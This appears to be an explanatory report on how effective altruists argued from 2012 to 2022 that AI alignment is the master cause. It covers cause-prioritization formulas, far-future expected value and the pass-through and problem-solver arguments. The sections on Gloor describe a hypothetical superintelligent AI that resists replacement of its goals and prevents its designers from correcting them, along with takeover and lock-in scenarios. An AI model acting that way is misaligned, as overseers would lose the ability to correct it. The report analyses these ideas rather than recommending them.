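# Alignment as the master problem in effective altruism, 2012 to 2022

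## How effective altruists compared causes, and where AI stood in 2012

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. They compare charities, and they also compare whole problems, such as malaria and pandemics, which they call cause prioritization. The aim is to decide where an extra dollar or year of work would achieve the most. Between about 2012 and 2022, some effective altruists argued that the most important problem was making sure that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would share human aims. They argued that such an AI could then deal with poverty, disease and most of the other problems the movement had set out to relieve, though few people held this view in its strongest form.

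### The groups of 2012

The movement's best-known work in 2012 concerned global poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started GiveWell as a full-time project in 2007, after leaving their jobs and raising $300,000 from former coworkers, to find out which charities helped people. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill co-founded Giving What We Can, which encouraged people to give to charities of that kind. He and Benjamin Todd also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing a career that does good. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd traces the project to figures that another philosopher, Toby Ord, showed him. The figures ranked health treatments in poor countries by how much ill health each prevented per dollar, and the best were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The analysis turned out to contain mistakes that overstated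 the top result, but the best treatments stayed at the top after correction.

Two other groups worked on the long-run future. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its mission, as rewritten that year, was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats that could end civilization or permanently cripple it.

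These circles overlapped a good deal. When Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, interviewed the philosopher Nick Beckstead for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Beckstead had just joined FHI and sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had previously been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell. Todd says that he and his colleagues first met the case for future generations through researchers at FHI.

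Despite this overlap, views differed, and AI sat near the edge of the movement. Karnofsky thought the risks from AI were enormous but, as he confirmed in January 2012, did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. 80,000 Hours had been following the subject, but did not settle on AI as the most likely source of the next great transformation until 2016. By 2012, however, GiveWell had begun to look beyond its usual charities. Its new arm, GiveWell Labs, was to consider any cause, and Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, reported that it had spent the past few months on choosing causes before investigating one in depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, a GiveWell post from the same month, the staff guessed that the choice of cause explained most of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does. (GiveWell Labs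 later became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving.) Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell's biggest open question was probably whether to stay with traditional charities or broaden the search.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

EA organizations adopted a common measure for comparing causes, with three factors: how big a problem is (scale), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness), and how far additional resources would go toward solving it (tractability, or "solvability"). Nobody had this measure in finished form in 2012. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the idea came from Karnofsky around 2013 and the exact version from Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014. Giving What We Can's *Choosing a Cause to Support* offers donors a looser version, with "need for more funding" in place of neglectedness.

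In the exact version each factor is a ratio, and the ratios multiply:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear in one numerator and one denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The numbers in the following example with two diseases are all invented.

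| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Current yearly spending | $100 million | $1 million |
| % increase in resources from one extra dollar | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Healthy years per extra dollar | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Disease B is a fifth of the size of disease A and half as tractable, which together reduce the good a dollar does by a factor of ten. But disease B is also a hundred times as neglected, so a dollar does ten times as much good against it, buying a healthy year for $50 instead of $500.

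Neglectedness matters so much because effective altruists assume diminishing returns. Donors and researchers take the best opportunities first, so later money does less. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If so, each doubling of resources solves the same amount of the problem whether spending starts at $1 million or $1 billion, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what others already spend. The gaps in spending can be very large. Coefficient Giving notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives about 100 times as much research funding.

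80,000 Hours lists several weaknesses in the method. A narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one ("malaria" beats "global health"), so people can raise the score of a cause they favour by defining it more narrowly. Low spending is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast. For malaria, there is a record of what past money achieved, but when a solution needs new techniques, the score rests mostly on judgement. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* suggests a simpler form, which defines tractability as the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves and drops neglectedness as a separate factor. Neglectedness then matters only because it helps to estimate tractability.

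The largest judgement in the framework is hidden in the score for scale. 80,000 Hours assigns this score logarithmically, with two extra points meaning a factor of ten, and gives 14 points both to ending extreme poverty and to cutting the risk of human extinction by 1%. The organization calls this equivalence its own considered judgement, very sensitive to values, and admits that it cannot fully explain the reasoning. A donor who gives less weight to people not yet born would score extinction risk much lower, which would remove most of the case for working on AI. The framework therefore could not settle whether AI belonged at the top without first settling the moral question of how much weight to give future people.

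### Expected value and the far future

Effective altruists base much of their reasoning about the future on expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a 10% chance of solving a whole problem is worth as much as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. A small chance of a very large gain can therefore be worth more than a safe, modest gain.

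Karnofsky and Beckstead argued about when a small chance of averting a huge loss justifies a donation, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Karnofsky wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He worried about cases, known as "Pascal's mugging", in which nobody has any real sense of the probability but the stakes are so huge that almost any guess seems to oblige one to pay. Beckstead replied that a voter in some American swing states has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks such a voter is being duped. If an effort had the same chance of cutting existential risk by 1%, the expected cut would be one in a billion, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much. He also thought that one can often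 set a lower bound on a probability without knowing its exact value. Karnofsky replied that he could not find a lower bound he trusted for the existential-risk charities he had looked at. Beckstead granted that his analogy was imperfect, since a voter can count on many others to turn out.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. To show how such risks differ from other disasters, Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but far worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards.

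Bostrom had made the point about scale in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". The title refers to the loss from delay. Each year that humanity does not settle space, it loses the lives that people could have lived there. Bostrom argued that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should maximize the chance that humanity settles space at all, rather than try to get there sooner. If civilization could last a billion years, cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point gains ten million years in expectation, far more than any realistic speed-up of progress could gain. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss of the future through extinction or failure, rather than through delay.

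Ten years later, Beckstead (2013) worked out what one has to believe for this argument to hold in his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argues that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions, billions and trillions of years. If humanity has, as he supposes, at least a 1% chance of surviving a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of reaching 100 trillion, its expected duration is at least 10 billion years. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years. If future centuries go at least as well as the present one, that is at least 100 times better than making the present century go twice as well.

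Beckstead's multiplication assumes that a good period of history adds value whenever it happens and however much good came before it, and that the value of a gamble equals its expected value. Two groups of ethical views conflict with his argument. On person-affecting views, bringing happy people into existence does not count as a benefit, or counts for less. On other views, each further period of good history adds less value than the last, perhaps up to a ceiling. Beckstead argues that only the strictest versions of these views defeat his thesis, and that those versions have consequences that are hard to accept. On a strict person-affecting view, for example, extinction would hardly matter except for its effect on people now alive.

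The assumption about gambles gives him more trouble. The simplest principles that support his thesis also imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any chance of a finite one. He admits that he cannot avoid this without giving up some principle he thinks obvious. He also writes that the thesis could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence, though he does not have great confidence in it.

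Beckstead's thesis also does not single out AI, and he did not even share Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk should dominate. He used "trajectory change" for any lasting shift in how the future unfolds, from averting extinction to a small, persistent improvement in values or political institutions. Ordinary good works may also have long-run effects, since curing a child's blindness helps the child, then the people that child goes on to help, and so on. He wrote that nobody knew whether the best way to shape the future was broad, such as better education, or targeted at a single danger.

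MacAskill later helped introduce the word "longtermism" for the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) cites Bostrom's paper and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents.

### Three claims about AI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers, or humanity, intend. In 2012 people more often spoke of "Friendly AI", and MIRI's mission statement included the phrase "humane, stable goals".

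Several different claims can justify ranking alignment first among causes, and people often confuse them. The most modest is that AI is the largest single existential risk. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* comes close to this claim, with risks from advanced AI at the top of its current ranking. Someone can believe it and still give the next dollar to another cause. Suppose AI carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and engineered pandemics 3% (invented numbers again), the two were equally tractable, and AI already had twice the funding. The next dollar would then do more good against pandemics.

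A bolder claim, which this report calls the pass-through argument, is that nearly all our influence on the far future comes from our effect on how advanced AI is built. Muehlhauser combined it with Beckstead's thesis in 2013. If the argument is right, a bed net still protects a child from malaria this year, but its effect on the far future depends almost entirely on whether it changes how AI develops.

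Another argument, called the problem-solver argument here, is that aligned AI would solve most other problems, so they need less work now. Even someone who cares only about people alive today could accept it, if the AI came soon enough. Todd holds a mild form of it. He expects the wealth from advanced AI to make ending global poverty far easier, but not to guarantee it.

Only the pass-through and problem-solver arguments make alignment a master problem, meaning that the value of work on other causes depends on it. If AI is only the largest risk, work on malaria and pandemics is still valuable in its own right, and donors can use the three factors to decide where each additional dollar should go. The two bolder arguments are also independent of each other. An AI that wiped out humanity would support the pass-through argument without curing any diseases. Someone could also expect aligned AI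 to end most diseases but doubt that a donor in 2012 could affect whether AI turned out aligned.

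## The argument that all influence on the future passes through AI

Luke Muehlhauser set out the pass-through argument in June 2013 in "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism", a short post on MIRI's website. He ran MIRI at the time, so the conclusion favoured his own organization. A month later he recommended the post in MIRI's newsletter, *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013). The newsletter also reported that MIRI had presented at the Effective Altruism Summit, which drew more than 60 people to Oakland, California. Muehlhauser called the argument a sketch. He wrote that it was hard to estimate the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets, and harder to do so for attempts to shape the far future.

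### Muehlhauser's route from the far future to AI

Muehlhauser started from Beckstead's thesis that what matters most is the path along which our descendants develop, and from Beckstead's "rough future-shaping argument" for it. According to this argument, some of what people do now has ripple effects that help decide which path history takes. An action that moves history onto a better path, whether by preventing extinction or by making a lasting future wiser and less violent, can therefore have vastly more expected value than one with only immediate benefits.

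Muehlhauser acknowledged that the argument so far could favour ordinary charity. Iodine deficiency harms children's mental development, so ending it in India could produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, who might improve humanity's chances of getting safely through the century. Muehlhauser thought this unlikely and offered it only as an illustration.

Muehlhauser brought AI into the argument by adding the premise that machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, is probably inevitable. If so, he argued, any influence we have on the far future "must almost entirely pass through" our influence on how that superintelligence develops. He put this claim in quotation marks without naming its author, but he was quoting his own comment on an essay by Beckstead (2013), *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste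 argument*, which appeared nine days before the MIRI post. The comment originally referred to a superintelligent "singleton", Bostrom's term for a decision-maker so powerful that it has essentially no competitors. When another reader asked why there should be only one, Muehlhauser deleted the word and said that his point held without it.

His reason was that a superintelligence might be so effective that it would override every other trend. The future would then depend on the values its makers had written into it, deliberately or by accident. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the worry behind this in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Many researchers had argued that an AI able to improve itself could become too powerful for people to stop it from achieving its goals. One proposed solution is to make it want what people want before it reaches that point, but people find it difficult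 to specify what they want.

Muehlhauser compared the situation to launching a space probe. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant solar systems away from us, and eventually nothing sent from Earth will be able to reach them. Suppose humanity sends one probe to colonize those systems before then. A war, a cure or a change of government on Earth would affect them only if it changed what the probe carried.

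The comparison makes the logic easy to see, but it also assumes much of the conclusion. A probe has a launch date, after which nobody can alter the probe. People would go on living alongside a superintelligence, and whether they could still influence it would depend on how it works and how quickly it takes over. The comparison also leaves open what kind of work before the launch is best, since better schools might produce better engineers, who would build a better probe.

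That second gap came up in the comment from which Muehlhauser took his quotation. Someone had once told him that the ripple effects of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, were more likely to improve the development of superintelligence than direct work on AI was. Muehlhauser found this implausible, but he admitted that people understood little about ripple effects in general, or about how research like MIRI's would affect the world. So two people could fully accept the pass-through claim and still disagree about where to donate.

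### The argument in five steps

Beckstead suggested a more formal version to Muehlhauser in private correspondence, without necessarily endorsing it, and Muehlhauser printed it in a footnote. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Humanity's future is, to a first approximation, the only thing that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. Any project that improves how machine intelligence develops therefore starts with a very strong case in its favour.
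4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way of bringing about such an improvement.
5. Friendly AI research therefore starts with a very strong case in its favour.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises. Muehlhauser wrote that the other two follow "informally" from the steps before them. He relied on Beckstead's dissertation for step 1, so anyone who rejects the dissertation's moral assumptions can reject the argument at that step.

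For step 2 he referred readers to the book on superintelligence that Bostrom was then writing. This premise is hard to test because "how machine intelligence develops" can be read narrowly or broadly. Later longtermists have named several other decisions that could shape the very long run. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources beyond Earth among the challenges that may determine how well the future goes. *How to make the future better* adds that whoever first gains the unclaimed resources of the solar system could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance. A defender of step 2 can reply that these matters are part of how AI develops, because people will settle them with the help of superintelligent AI or under its control. But that reply makes step 4 harder to believe, because technical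 research is less obviously the best way to improve the development of AI if that development includes the law of outer space.

Other catastrophes raise a similar difficulty. Muehlhauser thought that a global disaster that stopped scientific progress was the most likely thing to prevent superintelligence. Someone who averted such a disaster would have an enormous effect on the far future without working on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and put more weight on AI than almost anyone, accepted a version of this point in the comments on Beckstead's essay. He wrote that if he thought Friendly AI was an easy problem, or that competent people were certain to solve it, he would concentrate on something like preventing a war fought with nanotechnology. Step 2 therefore leaves room for work on other threats to human survival, though much less for work on poverty.

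Step 3 does not strictly follow from the first two, because the future can depend heavily on something that a given project barely changes. A project's effect has two parts:

> effect on the future = (improvement in how AI develops × how much the future depends on that) + effects by all other routes

Step 2 concerns only how much the future depends on AI, not how much any project improves AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of the future's value depends on how AI develops and 1% on everything else. A research programme that improved the AI share by one part in a million would add about one millionth to the value of the future. A political reform that permanently improved the remaining share by one part in a thousand would add ten millionths, about ten times as much.

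Muehlhauser could answer that no such reform would be permanent, since superintelligence might override it. If he is right, even a tiny improvement to AI would do more for the far future than any reform. But the argument then works only if "almost entirely" means something extremely close to "entirely", which is a very strong prediction to make about a technology that did not exist.

Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 if "most promising" means that an extra researcher or dollar does the most good there. Muehlhauser called step 4 the most dubious part of the argument and the one earlier writers had explored least. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about MIRI's role. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a group like it, creating Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser was less confident that this was the best plan and hoped it would not be necessary. When they revised MIRI's mission statement in early 2013,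 they compromised on wording under which MIRI would build such a system only "as necessary".

Muehlhauser listed three possible "defeaters", each of which would undermine the argument if it turned out to be true:

- People should reject one or more of the moral assumptions behind Beckstead's thesis.
- Our effects on the far future do not almost entirely pass through the development of superintelligence.
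- Friendly AI research is not, at present, an especially efficient way to influence that development.

Under the last heading he listed rival uses of money and time: research on strategy for dealing with AI risk, better technological forecasting, improving science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality. Some of these are broad enough to appeal to a donor with no special interest in AI.

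He had himself moved from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. He gave his reasons that October at a meeting with Karnofsky and others, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He believed that nobody else would start on the technical problems, and that technical work attracted more capable people and more interest from universities. He also expected that only people trying to build the systems would be able to answer some of the strategic questions. These are reasonable grounds for a small organization to choose its next project, but they fall well short of showing that technical research was the best available way to improve the far future.

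The argument remained part of MIRI's case to the movement. In a profile for a book on effective altruism, MIRI (2014) again began with Beckstead's thesis and presented Friendly AI as perhaps "a particularly efficient way" to do good. Muehlhauser left MIRI in June 2015 to investigate nutrition science and other areas for the Open Philanthropy Project. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) cites his move as an example of useful exchange among groups whose members are not permanently committed to a single cause.

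### Gloor's version for people focused on suffering

Lukas Gloor reached a similar conclusion through a somewhat different argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016, last updated August 2019). The center, then called the Foundational Research Institute, studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Gloor addressed both people who hope for the best possible futures and "suffering-focused" altruists, who care most about reducing suffering and may see little value in creating more happy lives.

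Gloor admitted that the far future is difficult to predict, but he thought an altruist did not need to predict it in detail. It would be enough to find something that would last and respond well to unforeseen events. The United States Constitution still shapes American life after more than two centuries. The founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent the Second World War, but they contributed to the charter of the United Nations. People who influenced these institutions early had effects that continued long after their deaths.

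On this view, AI is "the ultimate lever". Gloor thought that the goals of a superintelligent AI would plausibly be much more stable than the values of human leaders or the principles in any constitution, and that such an AI could well stay in control for millions or even billions of years. He expected this stability because an AI chooses actions by the goals it has now. If its goal is to cure disease and its makers propose to replace that goal, it has a reason to resist, because a future version with a different goal would cure fewer diseases. The same reasoning applies to any other goal it might have.

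By the same reasoning, a mistake would also last. Gloor borrows an example from Bostrom in which designers tell an AI to make people smile and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The AI might fully understand what the designers meant, but it would pursue the goal they actually gave it. If it also prevented them from correcting that goal, they would have had only one chance to get it right.

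Gloor expected that in a future without AI, the good people do in the next few decades would "dilute" as societies changed or collapsed. A reformer might win better treatment for farm animals, only for a later government to reverse it. He called the impact of altruists in such futures "capped". He also thought less was at stake in them, because a superintelligent AI would settle space faster and more efficiently than people could, and would use far more matter and energy for its own purposes, for good or ill.

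These claims let Gloor rely on a weaker forecast than Muehlhauser, who thought superintelligence was probably inevitable. Gloor put the chance that machines surpass human intelligence this century above 15% even on very conservative assumptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one project would do 1,000 units of good if superintelligence arrives and none if it does not, while a rival would do 10 units only if it does not. At a 15% chance of superintelligence, the AI project is worth 150 units in expectation and its rival 8.5. The AI project stays ahead until the chance falls to about 1%. But the figure of 1,000 units includes a guess about whether the project would succeed. If the project had only a thousandth of that effect, its rival would be worth far more at the same 15% chance.

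Gloor knew that critics might call this reasoning "Pascalian", as in Pascal's mugging. He replied that smarter-than-human AI and the settlement of space fit the known laws of nature, and that it would be a big surprise if either proved impossible. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is fantasy, but it does not address Karnofsky's earlier doubt that anyone could put a trustworthy lower bound on the chance that a particular donation would help.

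Gloor names poverty, mental illness and animal suffering as large problems today, and says altruists already have a good overview of where they can reduce such suffering cost-effectively. He looks beyond these problems because he expects the far future to contain vastly more suffering than the coming decades, so his case does not depend on AI ending poverty. An AI spreading through space might use sentient machines as workers, or run simulations of evolution that recreate millions of years of animal suffering. Two civilizations might fight a war across an enormous frontier. These fears depend on digital minds being able to suffer. Gloor argues that common views in the philosophy of mind allow for this, and that one would need great confidence to dismiss it.

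Gloor also ranks the outcomes differently from most people who worry about AI. If an AI killed everyone and filled space with machinery that felt nothing, he would consider this much better than other plausible outcomes, because it would contain no suffering. An AI with nearly the right values could do worse. It might create astronomical numbers of sentient beings because its makers wanted more life, and then misjudge how those beings felt or not care. Muehlhauser had touched on this possibility at the October 2013 meeting, where he wanted to know how many AI designs close to Friendly AI would be worse than an indifferent AI. For a suffering-focused donor, then, research that brought AI closer to human values without getting all the way could do harm.

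Gloor asked altruists to choose projects by their long-term consequences, and especially by how they might affect futures that superintelligent AI controls. He did not conclude that everyone should do technical work on alignment, or even spend their time thinking about AI. He wrote that whether narrow or broad efforts would best influence such futures needed further study. He tentatively suggested, among other things, raising concern for animals and for the suffering of "weird" minds, particularly among groups likely to control the goals of advanced AI. He warned that such efforts might achieve nothing if researchers never learned how to give an AI the values they intended. Gloor thus kept something close to Beckstead's second step and left the fourth open, but Vinding (2018) still replied to his case at length in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*.

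### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument works only if superintelligence is likely enough to plan around. Gloor cites a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers by what year there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2050 and the mean 2072. He adds that programmers who couldn't design such an AI themselves might eventually copy the workings of a human brain onto a computer. Someone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely must therefore be confident that both routes will fail. Neither point shows that the change would be sudden. Vinding writes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that such a future could emerge over many decades or even centuries. In that case, there might be no single moment like the launch of the probe, and later generations would have many chances to intervene.

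The argument also requires the AI's goals to last. Beckstead thought this persistence set AI apart, and recommended classing it with long-term "lock in" of technology or culture rather than with global catastrophes. He had explained elsewhere that future people can usually repair the flaws they inherit, but may not recognize them as flaws if their values have changed. An AI that protects its own goals would be an extreme case of this.

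However, an AI that wants to keep its goals may be unable to keep its power. Gloor's definition of AI allows for several interacting systems, and Muehlhauser did not think his argument required a single AI. If AIs with different goals had to compete or bargain, the result would depend on their relative strength as well as their makers' intentions. Gloor noted that the case for influencing AI is strongest if one system ends up without rivals.

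His account of stability also assumes that an AI has a definite goal to protect. He suggested in a footnote that people mostly have a loose set of values that shift over time, and that they may be careless about preserving them. He expected AI to be different because designers usually build systems to find the best option available, as a chess program looks for the best move. An AI with looser, more human values would be a less reliable way to influence the future. So would an AI that willingly accepted correction, because people could change its aims later and less would depend on what anyone did beforehand.

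Finally, people working today have to be able to influence the goals of an AI that strangers may build decades later. Gloor took some encouragement from the physicist Leó Szilárd, who lobbied for precautions around nuclear bombs well before anyone had built one. Muehlhauser feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics of Friendly AI in time. At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky asked whether MIRI's research was likely to directly affect how AI turned out. But Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making some random AI project safe by showing it a set of results 30 years later. He thought the project would have to have taken the danger seriously from the start.

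## The argument that aligned AI would solve the other problems

The problem-solver argument concerns what an aligned AI would do once built. It can appeal to donors unpersuaded by the pass-through argument, because it does not depend on a view about the next billion years. However, the writers who first made the argument were mostly comparing technologies. They wanted to know whether the world would be safer if superintelligence came before or after other dangerous inventions, and their answer does not by itself rank causes.

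### What a superintelligence could do

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) already contained most of the argument. He wrote that superintelligence might be "the last invention humans ever need to make", because it would be better than people at inventing everything else. He found it hard to think of a problem that it could not solve or at least help with. He expected it to develop advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, and thought it could then eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds.

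An AI that could end poverty might still not do so. Bostrom warned that its creators might build it to serve only themselves. He argued that all humans, at least, should get a significant share of the benefits, and that if the benefits were vast enough, the exact division would matter less, since even a tiny share would buy a very long and very good life. That is a fair reply to worries about inequality, but it doesn't help anyone who gets no share. The problem-solver argument therefore requires alignment to mean more than obedience to an AI's makers, since an AI that faithfully obeyed a small group could leave poverty unchanged.

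In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI with nanotechnology would presumably be powerful enough to solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. He doubted that such an AI would set out to cure cancer specifically. It might instead work on the underlying problem, which is that nobody can program biological cells, and solving that would cure cancer, diabetes and obesity. On this view, a charity that funds research on one disease is working on a small part of a problem that the AI would solve completely.

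Yudkowsky also thought it could happen quickly. He described an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and gets from solving protein folding to working nanotechnology in about a week, though he admitted that he had made the scenario up. He called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" because a design that would hurt people if the AI were all-powerful is a bad design whether or not the AI has that power. The assumption is sensible for avoiding harm but risky for deciding which problems can wait. A donor who gives up on malaria research because AI will cure malaria is relying on the AI actually becoming that powerful, and soon.

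In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) made the milder claim that smarter-than-human AI might help people wipe out diseases, reduce the long-term danger from nuclear weapons and lead richer lives. They were answering people such as Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had suggested regulating and restricting dangerous technologies worldwide. They argued that AI offered benefits as large as its risks, and that those benefits would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They did not compare alignment with the causes donors already supported.

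### Why the order of inventions matters

Bostrom also argued in his 2003 paper that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect people from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and would still face the risks of superintelligence afterwards.

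Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 5% chance of catastrophe if people face it without superintelligence, and that superintelligence carries a 10% chance whenever it arrives. If nanotechnology arrives first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 95% × 90%, or 85.5%. If superintelligence arrives first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 90%. Developing superintelligence first raises the chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points, even though neither technology is safer in itself.

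The argument depends on an asymmetry that Yudkowsky described in 2008. He suggested asking, for any two technologies, whether each would help with the other. He thought Friendly AI should help considerably with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier. It might even make matters worse, since huge, cheap computers would let people build powerful AI without understanding it well. He wrote that "generally speaking, a success on Friendly AI should help solve nearly any other problem." The same asymmetry applies to engineered pandemics. A friendly superintelligence could presumably design vaccines and detect outbreaks, but preventing pandemics would not show people how to give an AI the right goals.

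Yudkowsky expected that making people more intelligent would make Friendly AI easier and help with other technologies. By his own test, such enhancement was therefore good to have early, and he did not think that AI should come before everything else. He chose to work on AI partly because he doubted that useful enhancement would arrive in time, and he wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found a technique easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

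People could also change the order by holding the other technology back. Yudkowsky thought this was much harder than speeding one up, because a small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of most people who might build it, and stopping it may take everyone's. He also distrusted plans to build defences before weapons, because attack usually requires less sophistication than defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and nobody has a shield that can stop a nuclear explosion. If he was right, a friendly superintelligence was a more realistic defence than a ban or a shield, though protecting the world would then depend on an invention that nobody yet knew how to make.

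Bostrom took up the question again in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, either by deploying countermeasures or by settling space so that no single disaster could end humanity. But he considered these risks comparatively small over the relevant period, and saw a larger benefit in reducing the risks that people create. He expected a superintelligence to make fewer mistakes than people do with new technologies, and to be better at recognizing when they called for precautions. He concluded again that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology.

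Bostrom treated this as a case of what he called differential technological development. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, gives the principle as slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones. Superintelligence is harder to classify than alignment research because it could be either dangerous or beneficial. A supporter of the principle could fund alignment research without wanting AI to arrive sooner.

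### State risks and step risks

Wanting superintelligence before nanotechnology is different from wanting it soon. In 2003 Bostrom wanted both, and concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". By 2014 he no longer favoured speed for its own sake, and a distinction in the book helps to explain why.

A state risk comes from staying in a condition, so it adds up over time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect it. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum names AI as perhaps the clearest example. Postponing the move does not reduce the risk unless people use the time to prepare.

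Some dangers are of both kinds. When biologists first learn how to make a pathogen that could kill most people, the world takes a step into a more dangerous condition. Engineered pandemics are then a state risk, because each year brings some chance that a laboratory will leak such a pathogen or that someone will release it on purpose, until good enough defences exist. If superintelligence provided those defences, each year sooner it arrived would remove a year of risk. Many longtermists rely on the related idea of a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but would become very low if humanity survived this period.

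How much this matters depends on the yearly risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence will arrive in 30 years with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if it goes well it will end all other risks. Until then the other risks stay constant from year to year, and the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe first is:

> risk before AI arrives = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)³⁰

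The last row of the table supposes that a rush brings AI ten years earlier but raises its own risk from 10% to 12%.

| | Other risks at 0.1% a year | Other risks at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another catastrophe before AI arrives in 30 years | 3% | 26% |
| Chance of catastrophe from AI when it arrives | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving everything, AI in 30 years | 87% | 67% |
| Chance of surviving everything, AI in 20 years at 12% risk | 86% | 72% |

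If the other risks total 0.1% a year, AI is more than three times as dangerous as all of them combined, but if they total 1% a year, they are more than twice as dangerous as AI, even though aligned AI would still end them all. The two are equal at about 0.35% a year, when the other risks also add up to 10%. Someone who accepts the whole problem-solver argument could therefore still put pandemics first.

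The best use of money can change in the same way. If a donation could cut either the risk from AI or the yearly rate of the other risks by a tenth, and that rate were 0.1%, spending it on AI would add about one percentage point to the chance of survival, and spending it on the other risks about 0.3. If the rate were 1%, spending it on AI would add about 0.7 points, and spending it on the other risks about 2. Real donations would not have equal effects on both, so a donor would still have to judge tractability and neglectedness.

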